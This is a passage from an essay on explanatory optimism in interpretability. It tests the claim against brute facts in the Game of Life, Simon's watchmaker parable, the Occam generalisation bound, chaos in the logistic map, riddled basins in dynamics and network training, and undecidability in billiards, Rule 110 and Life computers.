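Even a complete history of one pattern in the Game of Life leaves something out. In *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, Salo and Törmä (2022) studied predecessors, the states that the rule turns into a given state in one step. A state can have many predecessors. An empty grid, for instance, may have been empty one step earlier or contained a single live cell that died. R. Banks showed in 1971 that other patterns have no predecessor, so they can occur only at the start of a run.

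Salo and Törmä found a patch of 584 cells in Conway's Game of Life that can be on the grid at one step only if it was in the same place at the step before, whatever surrounds it. The patch is a 22 × 28 rectangle with eight cells missing from each corner. Conway had asked whether a stable pattern could have no predecessor but itself. The patch settles one version of his question, because it is part of a finite pattern that never changes if left alone. A glider can destroy the patch, which can then never reappear.

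To find it, they began with patterns that repeat forever in every direction. They took a 70 × 70 piece of each and worked out which of its cells must have had their current value one step earlier. For this they used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. They discarded the other cells and repeated the procedure on what was left until it stopped shrinking. No cells were left in any piece until they tried a pattern with a 6 × 6 tile, which they call kynnös, a Finnish word for tilled land.

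Suppose the patch is on the grid at step 1,000 and someone asks why. Some of the answer is easy:

- It has not changed because every live cell in it has two or three live neighbours, no dead cell has exactly three, and nothing has hit it. This is a short explanation that anyone can follow.
- It would be missing if a glider had destroyed it at step 500, so we can also answer what-if questions about it.
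- No other pattern could have turned into it, because the solver ruled out all the alternatives. This is a proof, but it consists of a computer search and gives a person little idea of why the alternatives fail.

We can't explain from inside the Game of Life why the patch is there in the first place. No grid without the patch ever leads to a grid with it, so if it was there at step 999, it was there at step 998, and so on back to step 0. There it is part of the starting state, which the rule doesn't determine. By contrast, the R-pentomino releases a glider after 69 steps, so we can explain where that glider came from by showing an earlier grid with no glider on it.

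In an essay of 1697, which appears in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, Leibniz imagined a geometry book that has always existed, with each copy made from an earlier one. We can explain any copy by pointing to the one before, but however far back we go, we never learn why there have always been such books, or why they have the contents they do. Leibniz concluded that the reason must lie outside the series, and that the reason for the world must likewise lie outside the world, in God.

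A patch on a computer has a reason outside the game, since somebody typed it in. But we can imagine a Game of Life universe with no beginning and nothing outside it, in which the patch has always existed. The patch's presence then seems to be a brute fact. A defender of the principle of sufficient reason would have to say either that such a universe is impossible or that the patch had to be there.

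The patch is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a system's history always explains what the system contains. But the universal claim is about behaviour, and the patch is a poor counterexample to it because what the patch does is easy to explain. Similarly, neural network training usually starts from random weights, so a network may detect French with one neuron rather than another because of the random numbers it started with, but we can still explain what the neuron does.

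### The track record of science

Leibniz also argued from experience that every fact has a sufficient reason. He wrote that we know many facts that have one and know of none that lacks one, so it is reasonable to assume the rest have one too. Later scientists found many more examples. For instance, the medieval philosopher Maimonides thought that astronomers could not properly explain certain facts about the heavens. In the 1790s, Salomon Maimon pointed out that Newton's physics had since explained them very well.

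The lack of known exceptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because when scientists fail to explain something, they normally record it as unsolved, not as having no explanation. We would therefore know of few exceptions even if many existed.

Interpretability researchers make a similar argument. In a discussion of the late-2022 forum post *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, one commenter recalled going into biology twelve years earlier expecting living things to be a hopeless mess, and finding them much less messy. The commenter thought the same had happened with neural networks, where people who looked inside kept finding fairly simple structure, though often not the structure they had guessed. Another commenter, who had done interpretability work, replied that their experience was different. They thought the early results ruled out only the extremes of networks being completely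 uninterpretable or very easy to interpret.

The biggest problem with the argument is that scientists tend to choose problems they think they can solve. The biologist Peter Medawar called research the art of the soluble, and a scientist who works only on hopeless problems is unlikely to get tenure. Physics textbooks cover two orbiting bodies at length because there is a simple formula for their paths, but there is no comparably simple formula for three bodies in general.

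This selection can have a large effect. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 phenomena have an explanation that people can understand. If scientists are good at spotting promising problems, they might attempt 100 phenomena, 90 of which have such an explanation, and succeed with all 90. Their success rate would be 90%, although only 10% of the 1,000 phenomena have such an explanation.

However, scientists do not always get to choose their problems. Doctors study diseases because people suffer from them, whether or not the causes look easy to find. They have had great success with infections and vitamin deficiencies, but much less with Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. Diseases are a fairer sample of problems than those in physics textbooks, and the results are encouraging but mixed.

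Interpretability researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the behaviours they will try to explain at random, before looking inside the network, and reporting the failures along with the successes. A high success rate on such a sample would be good evidence for the restricted claim. A collection of individual successes is much weaker evidence, because we don't know how many attempts it leaves out.

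### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems that arise step by step tend to consist of nearly separate parts. If so, a person could understand such a system one part at a time.

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds one part at a time, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora first makes units of ten parts that hold together by themselves. She then combines ten units into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes her 111 assemblies (100 small, ten large and one final), but an interruption undoes only the assembly she is working on.

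Simon supposed that there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. If p is this chance and q = 1 − p, the expected number of attempts to add a part before n additions in a row succeed is (1 − qⁿ)/(p qⁿ). This gives:

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in one assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing an assembly without interruption | 0.004% | 90% |
| Expected additions per finished assembly | 2.3 million | 10.6 |
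| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Expected additions per watch | 2.3 million | 1,170 |

So Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's estimate was about 4,000, because he compared the work each watchmaker loses in an interruption (about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora) and left out the work that goes into Hora's finished assemblies. Whatever the exact figure, if nature builds complex things step by step and often gets interrupted, most of the complex things we see should be built like Hora's watches.

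Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. Heat passes easily through the partitions, so the cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. If there are 20 rooms with ten cubicles each, we need 200 temperatures to describe the building at first but only 20 a little later. This is a coarse-graining, which means replacing detailed states with fewer, larger ones and looking for a rule that governs those. A person can then study one room without thinking about the others, or the whole building without thinking about cubicles.

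It isn't clear how well the watchmakers represent evolution. A half-finished watch is useless, but the ancestors of an animal with complicated eyes were complete animals with simpler eyes that worked. Evolution requires every intermediate form to survive, which is different from requiring each form to consist of separable parts.

The argument applies even less to neural networks. Training changes all or most of the weights together, and no part has to be finished before another can begin. A network halfway through training is already a complete network, but it performs worse than the final one. An interruption also loses little work, since engineers regularly save the weights and can resume from the last copy. The conditions that make Hora's method better are therefore absent.

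A network may have separable parts for other reasons. If a task divides into pieces that have little to do with each other, such as recognising dates and recognising faces, training may find a separate solution for each more easily. But researchers have to check this by looking inside networks, and can't infer it from the parable of the watchmakers.

Near-separability also helps only if the weak connections between parts stay unimportant when added together. Gross and colleagues could not show this even for their tiny network, because of its structureless noise.

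Simon knew his argument might reflect a bias in what people notice. He suggested that if some important complex systems lack this kind of structure, we may largely fail to observe or understand them.

### What a network must have learned in order to generalise

A network generalises if it does well on examples that were not in its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network that generalises must contain compressible structure, which researchers can try to extract. Training data comes from a world with regularities, and a network can do well on new examples only to the extent that it has picked these up. A regularity makes a shorter description possible, as it did for the pendulum. By contrast, a network trained on randomised data can memorise it but has nothing general to learn.

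A theorem known as the Occam bound seems to support this. Suppose that a predictor has a description K bits long, in a language fixed before anyone saw the data, and that its n training examples are independent draws from the same source as future examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − d,

error ≤ training error + √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n) ]

where "error" is the share of wrong answers on new examples and d is the probability of failure we are willing to allow.

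The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For any single predictor chosen in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). But training selects a predictor after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all possible predictors at once. We allow each predictor a failure probability of d × 2⁻ᴷ, which is smaller for predictors with longer descriptions. As long as no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most d. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to d × 2⁻ᴷ and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

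For example, suppose a predictor has a description of K = 10,000 bits, a million training examples and an allowed chance of failure of d = 1%. Then K ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/d) is about 4.6. Their sum divided by twice the number of examples is about 0.00347, and the square root of that is about 0.059. So, with at least 99% probability, the predictor's error on new examples is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than its training error.

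If we describe a network with a million 16-bit weights by listing them all, K is 16 million and the square root is about 2.35. The bound then guarantees only that the error is at most 235 percentage points above the training error, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. To get a useful guarantee for this network, we would need a much shorter description of it.

The theorem shows that predictors with short descriptions generalise. The converse doesn't follow, so the fact that such a network generalises doesn't prove that it has a short description. If a short rule is right about all of roughly a billion (2³⁰) possible inputs, and its answers are reversed on a random 1% of them, the resulting predictor is still right 99% of the time on new inputs. Yet an exact description of it would almost certainly need about 87 million bits, because the reversals follow no pattern.

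The short rule describes this predictor correctly for 99% of inputs, which is enough for many purposes. But it is wrong for all of the other 1%, and those are the inputs that matter to someone looking for rare and dangerous mistakes.

The description also only has to be short relative to the number of examples, because the bound depends mainly on the ratio of K to n. With ten trillion independent examples, a description of 100 billion bits, enough to fill about 25,000 books, gives the same guarantee of 5.9 points. Language models may realistically need descriptions this long, because they have to learn a huge number of facts that follow from no general rule, such as what each word means and who wrote which book. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

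Even a description that really is short may not help anyone understand the system. Eight bits define Rule 30 completely, but nobody knows a shortcut for computing its middle column. The interpretability researcher in the forum discussion argued that what is simple for a network need not be simple for a person, so we should ask how much of the network's performance a manual written for people could reproduce. In their made-up example, a network with 100 billion weights has a loss (a measure of how badly it predicts) of 2, and a manual of 300 kilobytes, about the length of a short book, achieves 2.5. We can't work out from the Occam bound how close a manual of a given length can get to the network's loss, so we have to measure it.

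### Whether humans can understand anything that can be understood

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that any other being can. He compares people to computers. Any ordinary computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory, so a laptop from 2005 could in principle do everything a modern data centre does, only much more slowly. If understanding is a kind of computation, and humans can carry out any computation with enough time and paper, then a more intelligent being might understand things faster than we do, but it could not understand anything that we couldn't.

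A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone patient could work through a chess program by hand and eventually beat a grandmaster without knowing why any of the moves were good. Similarly, if we simulated a superintelligent mind on paper, that mind might understand something while we understood only the arithmetic. The comparison with computers shows only that humans can perform any step-by-step simulation, given enough time. Deutsch's argument also requires that humans can form any idea a simulated mind forms, but some concepts may be impossible for us to learn.

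His conclusion also depends on an explanation existing. Even if humans can understand everything that any mind can, some behaviour may have no explanation of the required kind, so no mind could understand it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi model explanatory optimism on the comparison with computers. Their strong version holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak version holds that humans can understand most of it. The idea of a class comes from computer science, where researchers group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that intelligences of the same class could all understand each other, but they leave defining the classes to future work. Until someone defines them, explanatory optimism is difficult to test, because a defender could always say that a network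 nobody understands belongs to a higher class than ours.

They acknowledge that they have no argument that either version is true, and they ask other researchers to make the conjecture precise and then prove or refute it. They do argue that interpretability research can succeed only if the weak version is true. This may well be right, but it isn't evidence for the weak version, because the research might fail.

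The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a factual version of the principle of sufficient reason, which a single counterexample would refute, from a regulative version, which is a rule for researchers to keep looking when something seems to have no explanation. The philosopher Fatema Amijee has argued that anyone trying to explain why things are so must assume the principle until they discover a brute fact. An interpretability researcher could sensibly adopt explanatory optimism as a rule of this more modest kind, since people who assume there is no explanation rarely find one.

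But a policy is no reason to expect success with any particular network, and it doesn't specify when to give up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more than a policy. They write that interpretability researchers should consider working on something else if someone disproved even the weak version or argued convincingly against it.

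## Chaotic systems, which can be explained but not predicted far ahead

Chaotic systems follow exact rules with no chance involved, but nobody can forecast them far ahead, because tiny differences between two starting states soon become large. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed this in a simplified weather model in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) notes similar behaviour in models from physics, population biology and economics. If we can explain only what we can predict, much of what these systems do has no explanation, and the claim that every complex system has an explanation humans can understand is false.

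### The logistic map

One of the simplest chaotic systems is the logistic map. Its state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and its rule is

x′ = r x (1 − x)

where x′ is the next value of x and r is a fixed number between 1 and 4. The biologist Robert May made the map famous in 1976, partly as a model of an animal population. On this reading, x is the population as a share of the largest possible one, r sets how fast it grows when there is plenty of room, and the factor 1 − x represents crowding.

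When r is 2, a population that starts at 10% goes to 18%, 29.5%, 41.6% and 48.6%, and settles at 50%. Every other start between 0% and 100% also leads to 50%. An attractor is a state or set of states that trajectories approach in this way.

When r is 4, the population typically never settles. Here are two populations that start only 0.001 apart:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
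| First population | 0.300 | 0.840 | 0.538 | 0.994 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.321 | 0.872 | 0.448 |
| Second population | 0.301 | 0.842 | 0.533 | 0.996 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.258 | 0.765 | 0.719 |

For r = 4 there is an exact formula for every later value. We choose an angle a such that x₀ = sin²(a). The rule then gives

x₁ = 4 sin²(a) (1 − sin²(a)) = 4 sin²(a) cos²(a) = (2 sin(a) cos(a))² = sin²(2a)

So each step just doubles the angle, and after t steps

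x_t = sin²(2ᵗ a)

If a is exactly π/7, for example, the angle doubles to 2π/7, then 4π/7, then 8π/7. Since sin² repeats every π, 8π/7 gives the same value as π/7, and the population cycles through 0.188, 0.611 and 0.950. One million is one more than a multiple of three, so at step 1,000,000 the population will be 0.611. We can work this out without simulating anything, much as we can for the glider.

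The formula also shows how quickly a forecast goes wrong when we don't know the starting value exactly. An error in the angle doubles at every step. The error in x grows more at some steps than at others, but on average it doubles too, until it is as large as the range of x. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 after 33 steps, by which time the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

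We can see where the unpredictability comes from by writing a/π as a binary fraction. Doubling it moves every digit one place to the left, and we can drop any digit that passes the binary point because sin² repeats every π. The population at step 1,000 therefore depends only on the digits of a/π from the 1,001st onwards, and the first 1,000 digits give no information about it.

Geometrically, the rule stretches the lower half of the range, from 0 to ½, over the whole range, and does the same to the upper half, but in reverse. Stretching moves nearby values apart, while folding the range back on itself keeps them between 0 and 1. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that every chaotic system needs a mechanism like this.

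The long-run statistics are easy to predict. Doubling an evenly spread set of angles leaves it evenly spread, and for almost every start the angles visited over a long run are evenly spread between 0 and π. (The cycle from π/7 is an exception, but the chance of hitting such a start at random is zero.) The share of time the population spends below some value c is then the share of angles for which sin² is less than c, which is (2/π) arcsin(√c). Differentiating this gives the long-run density of x:

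ρ(x) = 1 / (π √(x(1 − x)))

This is an invariant density, because applying the rule to a large collection of populations distributed this way leaves the distribution unchanged. For c = 0.1, the formula gives (2/π) × 0.3218, or about 20.5%. So the population spends about a fifth of its time below a tenth of its maximum, twice as much as it would if all values were equally common.

Whether the logistic map is a counterexample therefore depends on what we want explained. We can't forecast the value at step 100 from a start measured to ten decimal places, but we can explain why we can't, and we can explain the 20.5%. Both explanations pass the five-part test. Even the value at step 100 has a short explanation, which is that we get it by doubling the exact starting angle 100 times, but we can't measure the start well enough to use it.

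The philosopher Stephen Kellert argues that chaos research gives us qualitative understanding, which means predicting general patterns rather than exact quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this understates what the research provides, because mathematicians can make rather precise predictions about chaotic models such as the logistic map.

Nobody knows the exact rule that a real population follows, and a small change to the rule can matter as much as a small change to the start. At r = 3.83, for instance, the logistic map settles into a repeating cycle of three values, although it is chaotic for some values of r on either side. This makes it difficult to confirm that a chaotic model of a real system is the right one, even when the model is fully understood.

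### Period doubling and Feigenbaum's constant

Some features of chaotic systems don't depend on the exact rule, such as the way many of them become chaotic. When r is between 1 and 3, the logistic map settles at 1 − 1/r. Close to this value, each step multiplies a small deviation by 2 − r. At r = 2.8 the factor is −0.8, so the population overshoots to one side and then the other, by less each time. Once r passes 3, small overshoots grow instead, and the population ends up alternating between a high value and a low one.

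As r increases further, this cycle of two values becomes a cycle of four, then eight, and so on:

| Length of the cycle | Value of r at which it appears | Distance to the next such value | This distance divided by the following one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00000 | 0.44949 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 3.44949 | 0.09460 | 4.66 |
| 8 | 3.54409 | 0.02032 | 4.67 |
| 16 | 3.56441 | 0.00435 | 4.67 |

The doublings come faster and faster, and infinitely many have happened by r ≈ 3.56995, where chaos begins. The ratio in the last column approaches 4.6692016…, known as Feigenbaum's constant. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum explains in *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems* that this constant is the same for all systems that become chaotic by this kind of period doubling. If we replace the logistic rule with x′ = r sin(πx), the doublings happen at different values of r but the ratio approaches the same number.

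The explanation starts with applying the rule twice. The graph of the logistic rule is a single hump. The graph of the rule applied twice has a smaller, upside-down hump in the middle, which looks much like the original when we flip it and magnify it about 2.5 times. At the onset of chaos, we can repeat this procedure indefinitely, and the shape approaches a particular curve. Feigenbaum's article in Los Alamos Science (1980) reports that this curve is the same whichever hump we start from.

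When a rule is slightly short of the onset of chaos, each repetition halves the length of its cycle and multiplies the rule's distance from the onset by about 4.669. A rule whose cycle is twice as long must therefore have started about 4.669 times closer.

This explanation also shows which details matter. The hump has to have a single, smoothly rounded top, like a parabola's. With a flatter top, like that of the curve 1 − x⁴, the constant would be about 7.28.

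Experimenters soon found period doubling in physical systems. Libchaber, Laroche and Fauve (1982), in *Period doubling cascade in mercury, a quantitative measurement*, heated a small cell of mercury and measured a ratio of 4.4 as the liquid's rolling motion changed. Linsay (1981), in *Period Doubling and Chaotic Behavior in a Driven Anharmonic Oscillator*, found that a very different system also agreed with the theory. *A very brief history of universality in period doubling* suggests that without such experiments, the theory would have remained a curiosity to most scientists outside mathematics.

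Philosophers disagree about how much this explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether we should be surprised to find the same patterns in models that share the same mathematics, and notes that describing a universal pattern is different from explaining it. Peter Smith (2009), in *Explanation*, replies in effect that we can at least partly explain period doubling by showing why it is common in a wide class of cases. Smith seems right about the ratio, because Feigenbaum's argument shows why the differences between the rules don't affect it. But the argument doesn't explain why heated mercury behaves like a rule with one hump. For that, we need to know something about mercury.

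### Riddled basins

In the logistic map at r = 4, we can't predict the population far ahead, but we always know its long-run statistics. Some systems have several attractors, and for these we may not even know which kind of long-run behaviour to expect. The set of starting states that lead to a given attractor is its basin of attraction. John Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism*, compares basins to continental drainage. Rain that falls on one side of the Rocky Mountains flows to the Pacific and rain on the other side flows to the Atlantic, and it is hard to tell where the rain will go only when it falls close to the divide.

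To measure the trouble, we can take many pairs of starting states a small distance ε apart and count the share f(ε) that end up at different attractors. This share is typically proportional to ε^α, where α is called the uncertainty exponent. Celso Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced an exponent of this kind and related it to the shape of the boundary between basins. Sommerer gives values for three systems, in each of which friction acts on a particle in a landscape with two valleys:

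| System | Uncertainty exponent | Effect of placing the particle ten times more precisely |
|---|---|---|
| The particle moves along a line with nothing pushing it | 1 | Uncertain share falls tenfold |
| A regular push keeps it moving chaotically along the line | 0.85 | Uncertain share falls about sevenfold |
| It has the same push but can also move sideways | about 0.01 | Uncertain share falls by about 2% |

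In the last of these systems, every starting point that leads to one valley has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to the other valley. Mathematicians call such basins riddled. Sommerer estimates that placing the particle ten billion times more precisely would reduce the uncertainty by only 25%.

The mathematician James Alexander discovered riddled basins by accident, when a computer program showed two attractors that seemed to cross. In 1992 he, James Yorke, Zhiping You and Ittai Kan proved that the basins were riddled. But their rule, z′ = z² − c z̄, acts on complex numbers and uses the mirror image z̄ of z. Some physicists suspected that the result came from this unusual feature and would not occur in ordinary mechanics.

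Sommerer and Edward Ott set out to settle this, and in 1993 they published an example that uses only Newton's laws. Palmer (1995), in *A Local Deterministic Model of Quantum Spin Measurement*, gives the details. A particle moves in a plane with coordinates x and y. Friction slows it, a regular push drives it back and forth in the x direction, and it also feels the force from the potential

V(x, y) = (1 − x²)² + (x + c) y²

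If the particle starts on the line y = 0 with no sideways velocity, nothing pushes it off, and it moves chaotically along the line forever. If it starts a little to one side, the sideways force on it is −2(x + c)y, which pulls it back towards the line when x is greater than −c and pushes it away when x is less than −c. With the friction and driving force that Sommerer and Ott chose, a particle near the line moves towards it on average if c is above about 1.7887. In their simulations with c slightly above this value, the particle either settles onto the line or escapes to infinity, and the basin of the line is riddled with starting points that lead to escape.

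We can understand why. Close to the line, the sideways forces are proportional to y, so over each swing they multiply the particle's distance from the line by some factor. This factor is usually less than 1, but it exceeds 1 when the particle spends long enough at the far left. Because the motion in x is chaotic, the logarithm of the distance behaves like a random walk with a downward drift. However close to the line the particle starts, some sequence of swings would carry it away, and every starting point has others near it that produce that sequence.

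The random-walk picture also gives approximate probabilities. Suppose the particle starts at distance y₀ and escapes if it ever reaches distance Y. If the logarithm of its distance falls at an average rate λ and its variance grows as 2Dt, then

chance of escape ≈ (y₀ / Y)^(λ/D)

If λ/D is ½, for example, starting 100 times closer to the line makes escape ten times less likely but never impossible. Ott, Sommerer and colleagues (1993) worked out scaling laws for such systems in *Scaling behavior of chaotic systems with riddled basins*. Palmer changed the potential so that the particle ended up on one of two lines and neither basin contained any safe region. The outcome for a particular start kept changing as he made the calculation more accurate. But the share of starts that led to each line varied smoothly with the starting distance, and he argues that these probabilities remain computable.

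We can also answer what-if questions. In Sommerer's version with two valleys, raising one number in the potential from 0.098 to 0.1 turns the average pull towards the line into a slight push away. The particle then never settles in either valley. It stays close to the line for long periods between bursts away from it.

Riddled basins are much rarer than chaos because they usually require a symmetry. In Sommerer and Ott's system, the forces on the two sides of the line are mirror images, so a particle on the line stays there. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) notes that most ordinary systems have no surface that trajectories can't leave. However, engineers often build symmetric systems. If two identical oscillators are connected and start in step, they stay in step. *Experimental and Numerical Evidence for Riddled Basins in Coupled Chaotic Systems* (Heagy, Carroll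 and Pecora, 1994) reports evidence of riddled basins in electronic circuits of this kind.

Neural networks also have many symmetries. If two neurons in the same layer start with identical weights, ordinary training changes both in the same way, so they stay identical. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) studies a network with two hidden neurons and shows that its training meets the known conditions for riddling. The uncertainty exponent was 0.080, so halving the uncertainty about where training ends up would require setting the starting weights about 5,800 times more precisely.

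They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, half of them mislabelled, training ended in 1,772 different outcomes, distinguished by which neurons had become inactive. The exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, even on hardware that gave exactly repeatable results. The functions the networks learned were similarly irreproducible. Ly and Gong claim only that the results for these larger networks are consistent with riddling, because they could not check its conditions directly.

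If they are right, there may be no usable explanation of why training produced one network rather than another, though researchers could still explain how the finished network works.

### Whether an explanation has to predict

Someone might object that none of this explains why a particular particle escaped. We would give the same account of pulls, pushes and random walks if it had settled onto the line, and an account that fits either outcome doesn't seem to explain the one that occurred. Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive theory of explanation supports the objection. If explaining an event means deducing it from premises, then someone who had those premises beforehand could have predicted the event.

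In *Explaining the Unpredictable*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1985) says he once held that any good theory of explanation should also make good predictions, but has changed his mind. He describes a golfer whose ball accidentally hits a tree branch and bounces into the hole. Nobody could have predicted this, because the slightest change in the angle would have sent the ball elsewhere. Yet once it has happened, we don't find it mysterious. The ball hit the branch at just the right angle, and it followed the same mechanics that we use to predict the paths of balls that hit nothing.

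Similarly, if we had filmed the escaping particle, we could point to the swings during which it spent too long at the far left. This would explain how it escaped, and we would know that it would have stayed near the line if those swings had been different. Engineers do something similar when they work out why a bridge failed.

Suppes's reply is less convincing if we ask why this particle escaped when another, which seemed to start in exactly the same place, did not. We can point to the different swings again, but then we have to explain why the swings differed. The only answer is that the starting positions differed in some distant decimal place, and running the rule from each leads to a different outcome. This answer is a step-by-step simulation, which we can't even carry out for a real particle because we can't measure its start precisely enough.

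The outcome of a single run in a riddled basin is a more serious candidate for a counterexample than anything in the logistic map at r = 4, but it isn't yet a proven one. For that map, a formula gives any later state directly from an exact start, even though the map is as unpredictable in practice as a coin toss. Nobody knows a similar formula for Sommerer and Ott's particle, but its unpredictability doesn't prove that none exists. Unpredictability limits what we can infer from an imprecise start, whereas undecidability means that no algorithm can answer every question of some kind, even when the start is known exactly.

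## Undecidable and computationally irreducible systems

Some deterministic systems are flexible enough to work as computers, which makes certain questions about their future undecidable. This doesn't prove that some complex systems have no explanation, although people sometimes take it as proof.

### How a bouncing particle can run any program

A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that stands over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine stops if it enters a halting state. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary program can.

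Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when it receives its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When we give D its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong either way. Therefore H can't exist, and this question, known as the halting problem, is undecidable.

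*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that a single moving particle can raise the same problem. Each step of the logistic map at r = 4 shifts a row of binary digits one place to the left and changes nothing else. Moore's maps first change a few digits near the binary point, and these digits determine whether the whole row then shifts left or right.

This is enough to imitate a Turing machine. We write out the tape with the binary point just before the cell under the head, and insert the machine's state immediately after the point. For example, the following machine adds one to a binary number written with its smallest digit first. In state A, if it reads 1, it writes 0, moves right and stays in A. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and enters the halting state H. Here it starts with 110, which is 3:

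```
start     … 0 . A 1 1 0 …
step 1    … 0 0 . A 1 0 …
step 2    … 0 0 0 . A 0 …
step 3    … 0 0 0 . H 1 …
```

The three cells now contain 001, which is 4.

We can turn the whole row into one point in a square. The digits after the binary point give the horizontal coordinate as a binary fraction, and the digits before it, read outwards, give the vertical coordinate. Moving the row one place to the left doubles the horizontal coordinate, dropping the digit that crosses the binary point, and roughly halves the vertical one. So each step of the machine cuts the square into a few blocks, moves them around, and stretches each in one direction while squeezing it in the other. If we write A as 0 and H as 1, the machine has halted when the first digit after the binary point is 1, so that the point representing the row is in the right half of the square.

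Moore then described how a particle could follow such a map by bouncing off a finite number of mirrors. The particle flies up through a flat surface, and the place where it crosses represents the point in the square. Pairs of curved mirrors stretch or squeeze the blocks by spreading or narrowing the possible paths, and other mirrors send the particle back up through the surface from below.

An algorithm that could always determine whether the particle will reach a given region would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Moore showed that it is also undecidable whether the particle's path repeats and whether the map is chaotic.

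He suspected that simpler mechanical systems might not be able to compute in this way. But *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proved that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can, though some of the walls need infinitely many wiggles.

### Rule 110 and the Game of Life

Moore had to design his mirrors, but some very simple automata can compute anything without having been designed to. In Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Most starting rows produce a regular background with small patterns moving across it, much like gliders.

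In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. He arranged the moving patterns so that their collisions follow the steps of a cyclic tag system, a minimal computer with a word of 0s and 1s and a list of other words that it cycles through, one per step. At each step it deletes the first digit of its word and, if that digit was 1, adds the current word from the list to the end. With the list 01, 1, the word 10 becomes 001, then 01, then 1. Cook showed that cyclic tag systems can imitate any Turing machine. In his construction, patterns that stay in place represent the word, and patterns arriving from the right bring the words to add. The starting row has to contain repeating patterns that extend forever in both directions.

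Conway and two colleagues described a computer in the Game of Life in 1982. Its signals are streams of gliders, in which a glider at the expected moment means 1 and a gap means 0. A steady stream from a glider gun can cross the signal so that gliders destroy each other when they meet. The gun's gliders then get through only where the signal has a gap, so the outgoing stream is the signal with its 0s and 1s swapped. Other arrangements of gliders perform other logical operations and store data.

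Enthusiasts have since built many such machines. Wolfram describes a pattern of 499 × 499 cells that behaves like a single cell of another Game of Life. He also describes a pattern that emits a spaceship (a small moving pattern) at step 100 + 120n only if n is prime.

### What undecidability does and doesn't prove

The people who built the prime-number pattern know why it works. Streams of gliders represent the multiples of each number and destroy the spaceships at positions that aren't prime. So part of an undecidable system can have an explanation that a person can follow.

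The Game of Life is undecidable in the sense that no single algorithm can take any starting pattern and determine whether, for example, it will ever die out. This does not imply that the fate of any particular pattern lacks an explanation. For any one pattern, some algorithm gives the right answer, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, though we may not know which.

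Moore illustrates how hard the halting problem is with a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. When he wrote this in 1990, nobody knew whether the machine would stop. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so we now know that it won't and why.

Physicists have found the same difference between the general question and particular cases. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that it is undecidable whether a material has a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy state. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) explains that physicists may still be able to calculate the gap for copper, but no single method can work for every material.

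Undecidability also requires something infinite, such as an endless tape or a position with infinitely many digits. A Game of Life on a closed grid of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. It must therefore return to an earlier state within that many steps, and we could in principle answer any question about its future by running it until it does. Some researchers conclude that undecidability has little practical importance. Moore disagreed, telling Quanta Magazine that it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Scientists do model the ocean as a continuous fluid because they can't follow every molecule. But for a real, finite system, the amount of computation an answer takes matters more than whether some algorithm would eventually find it.

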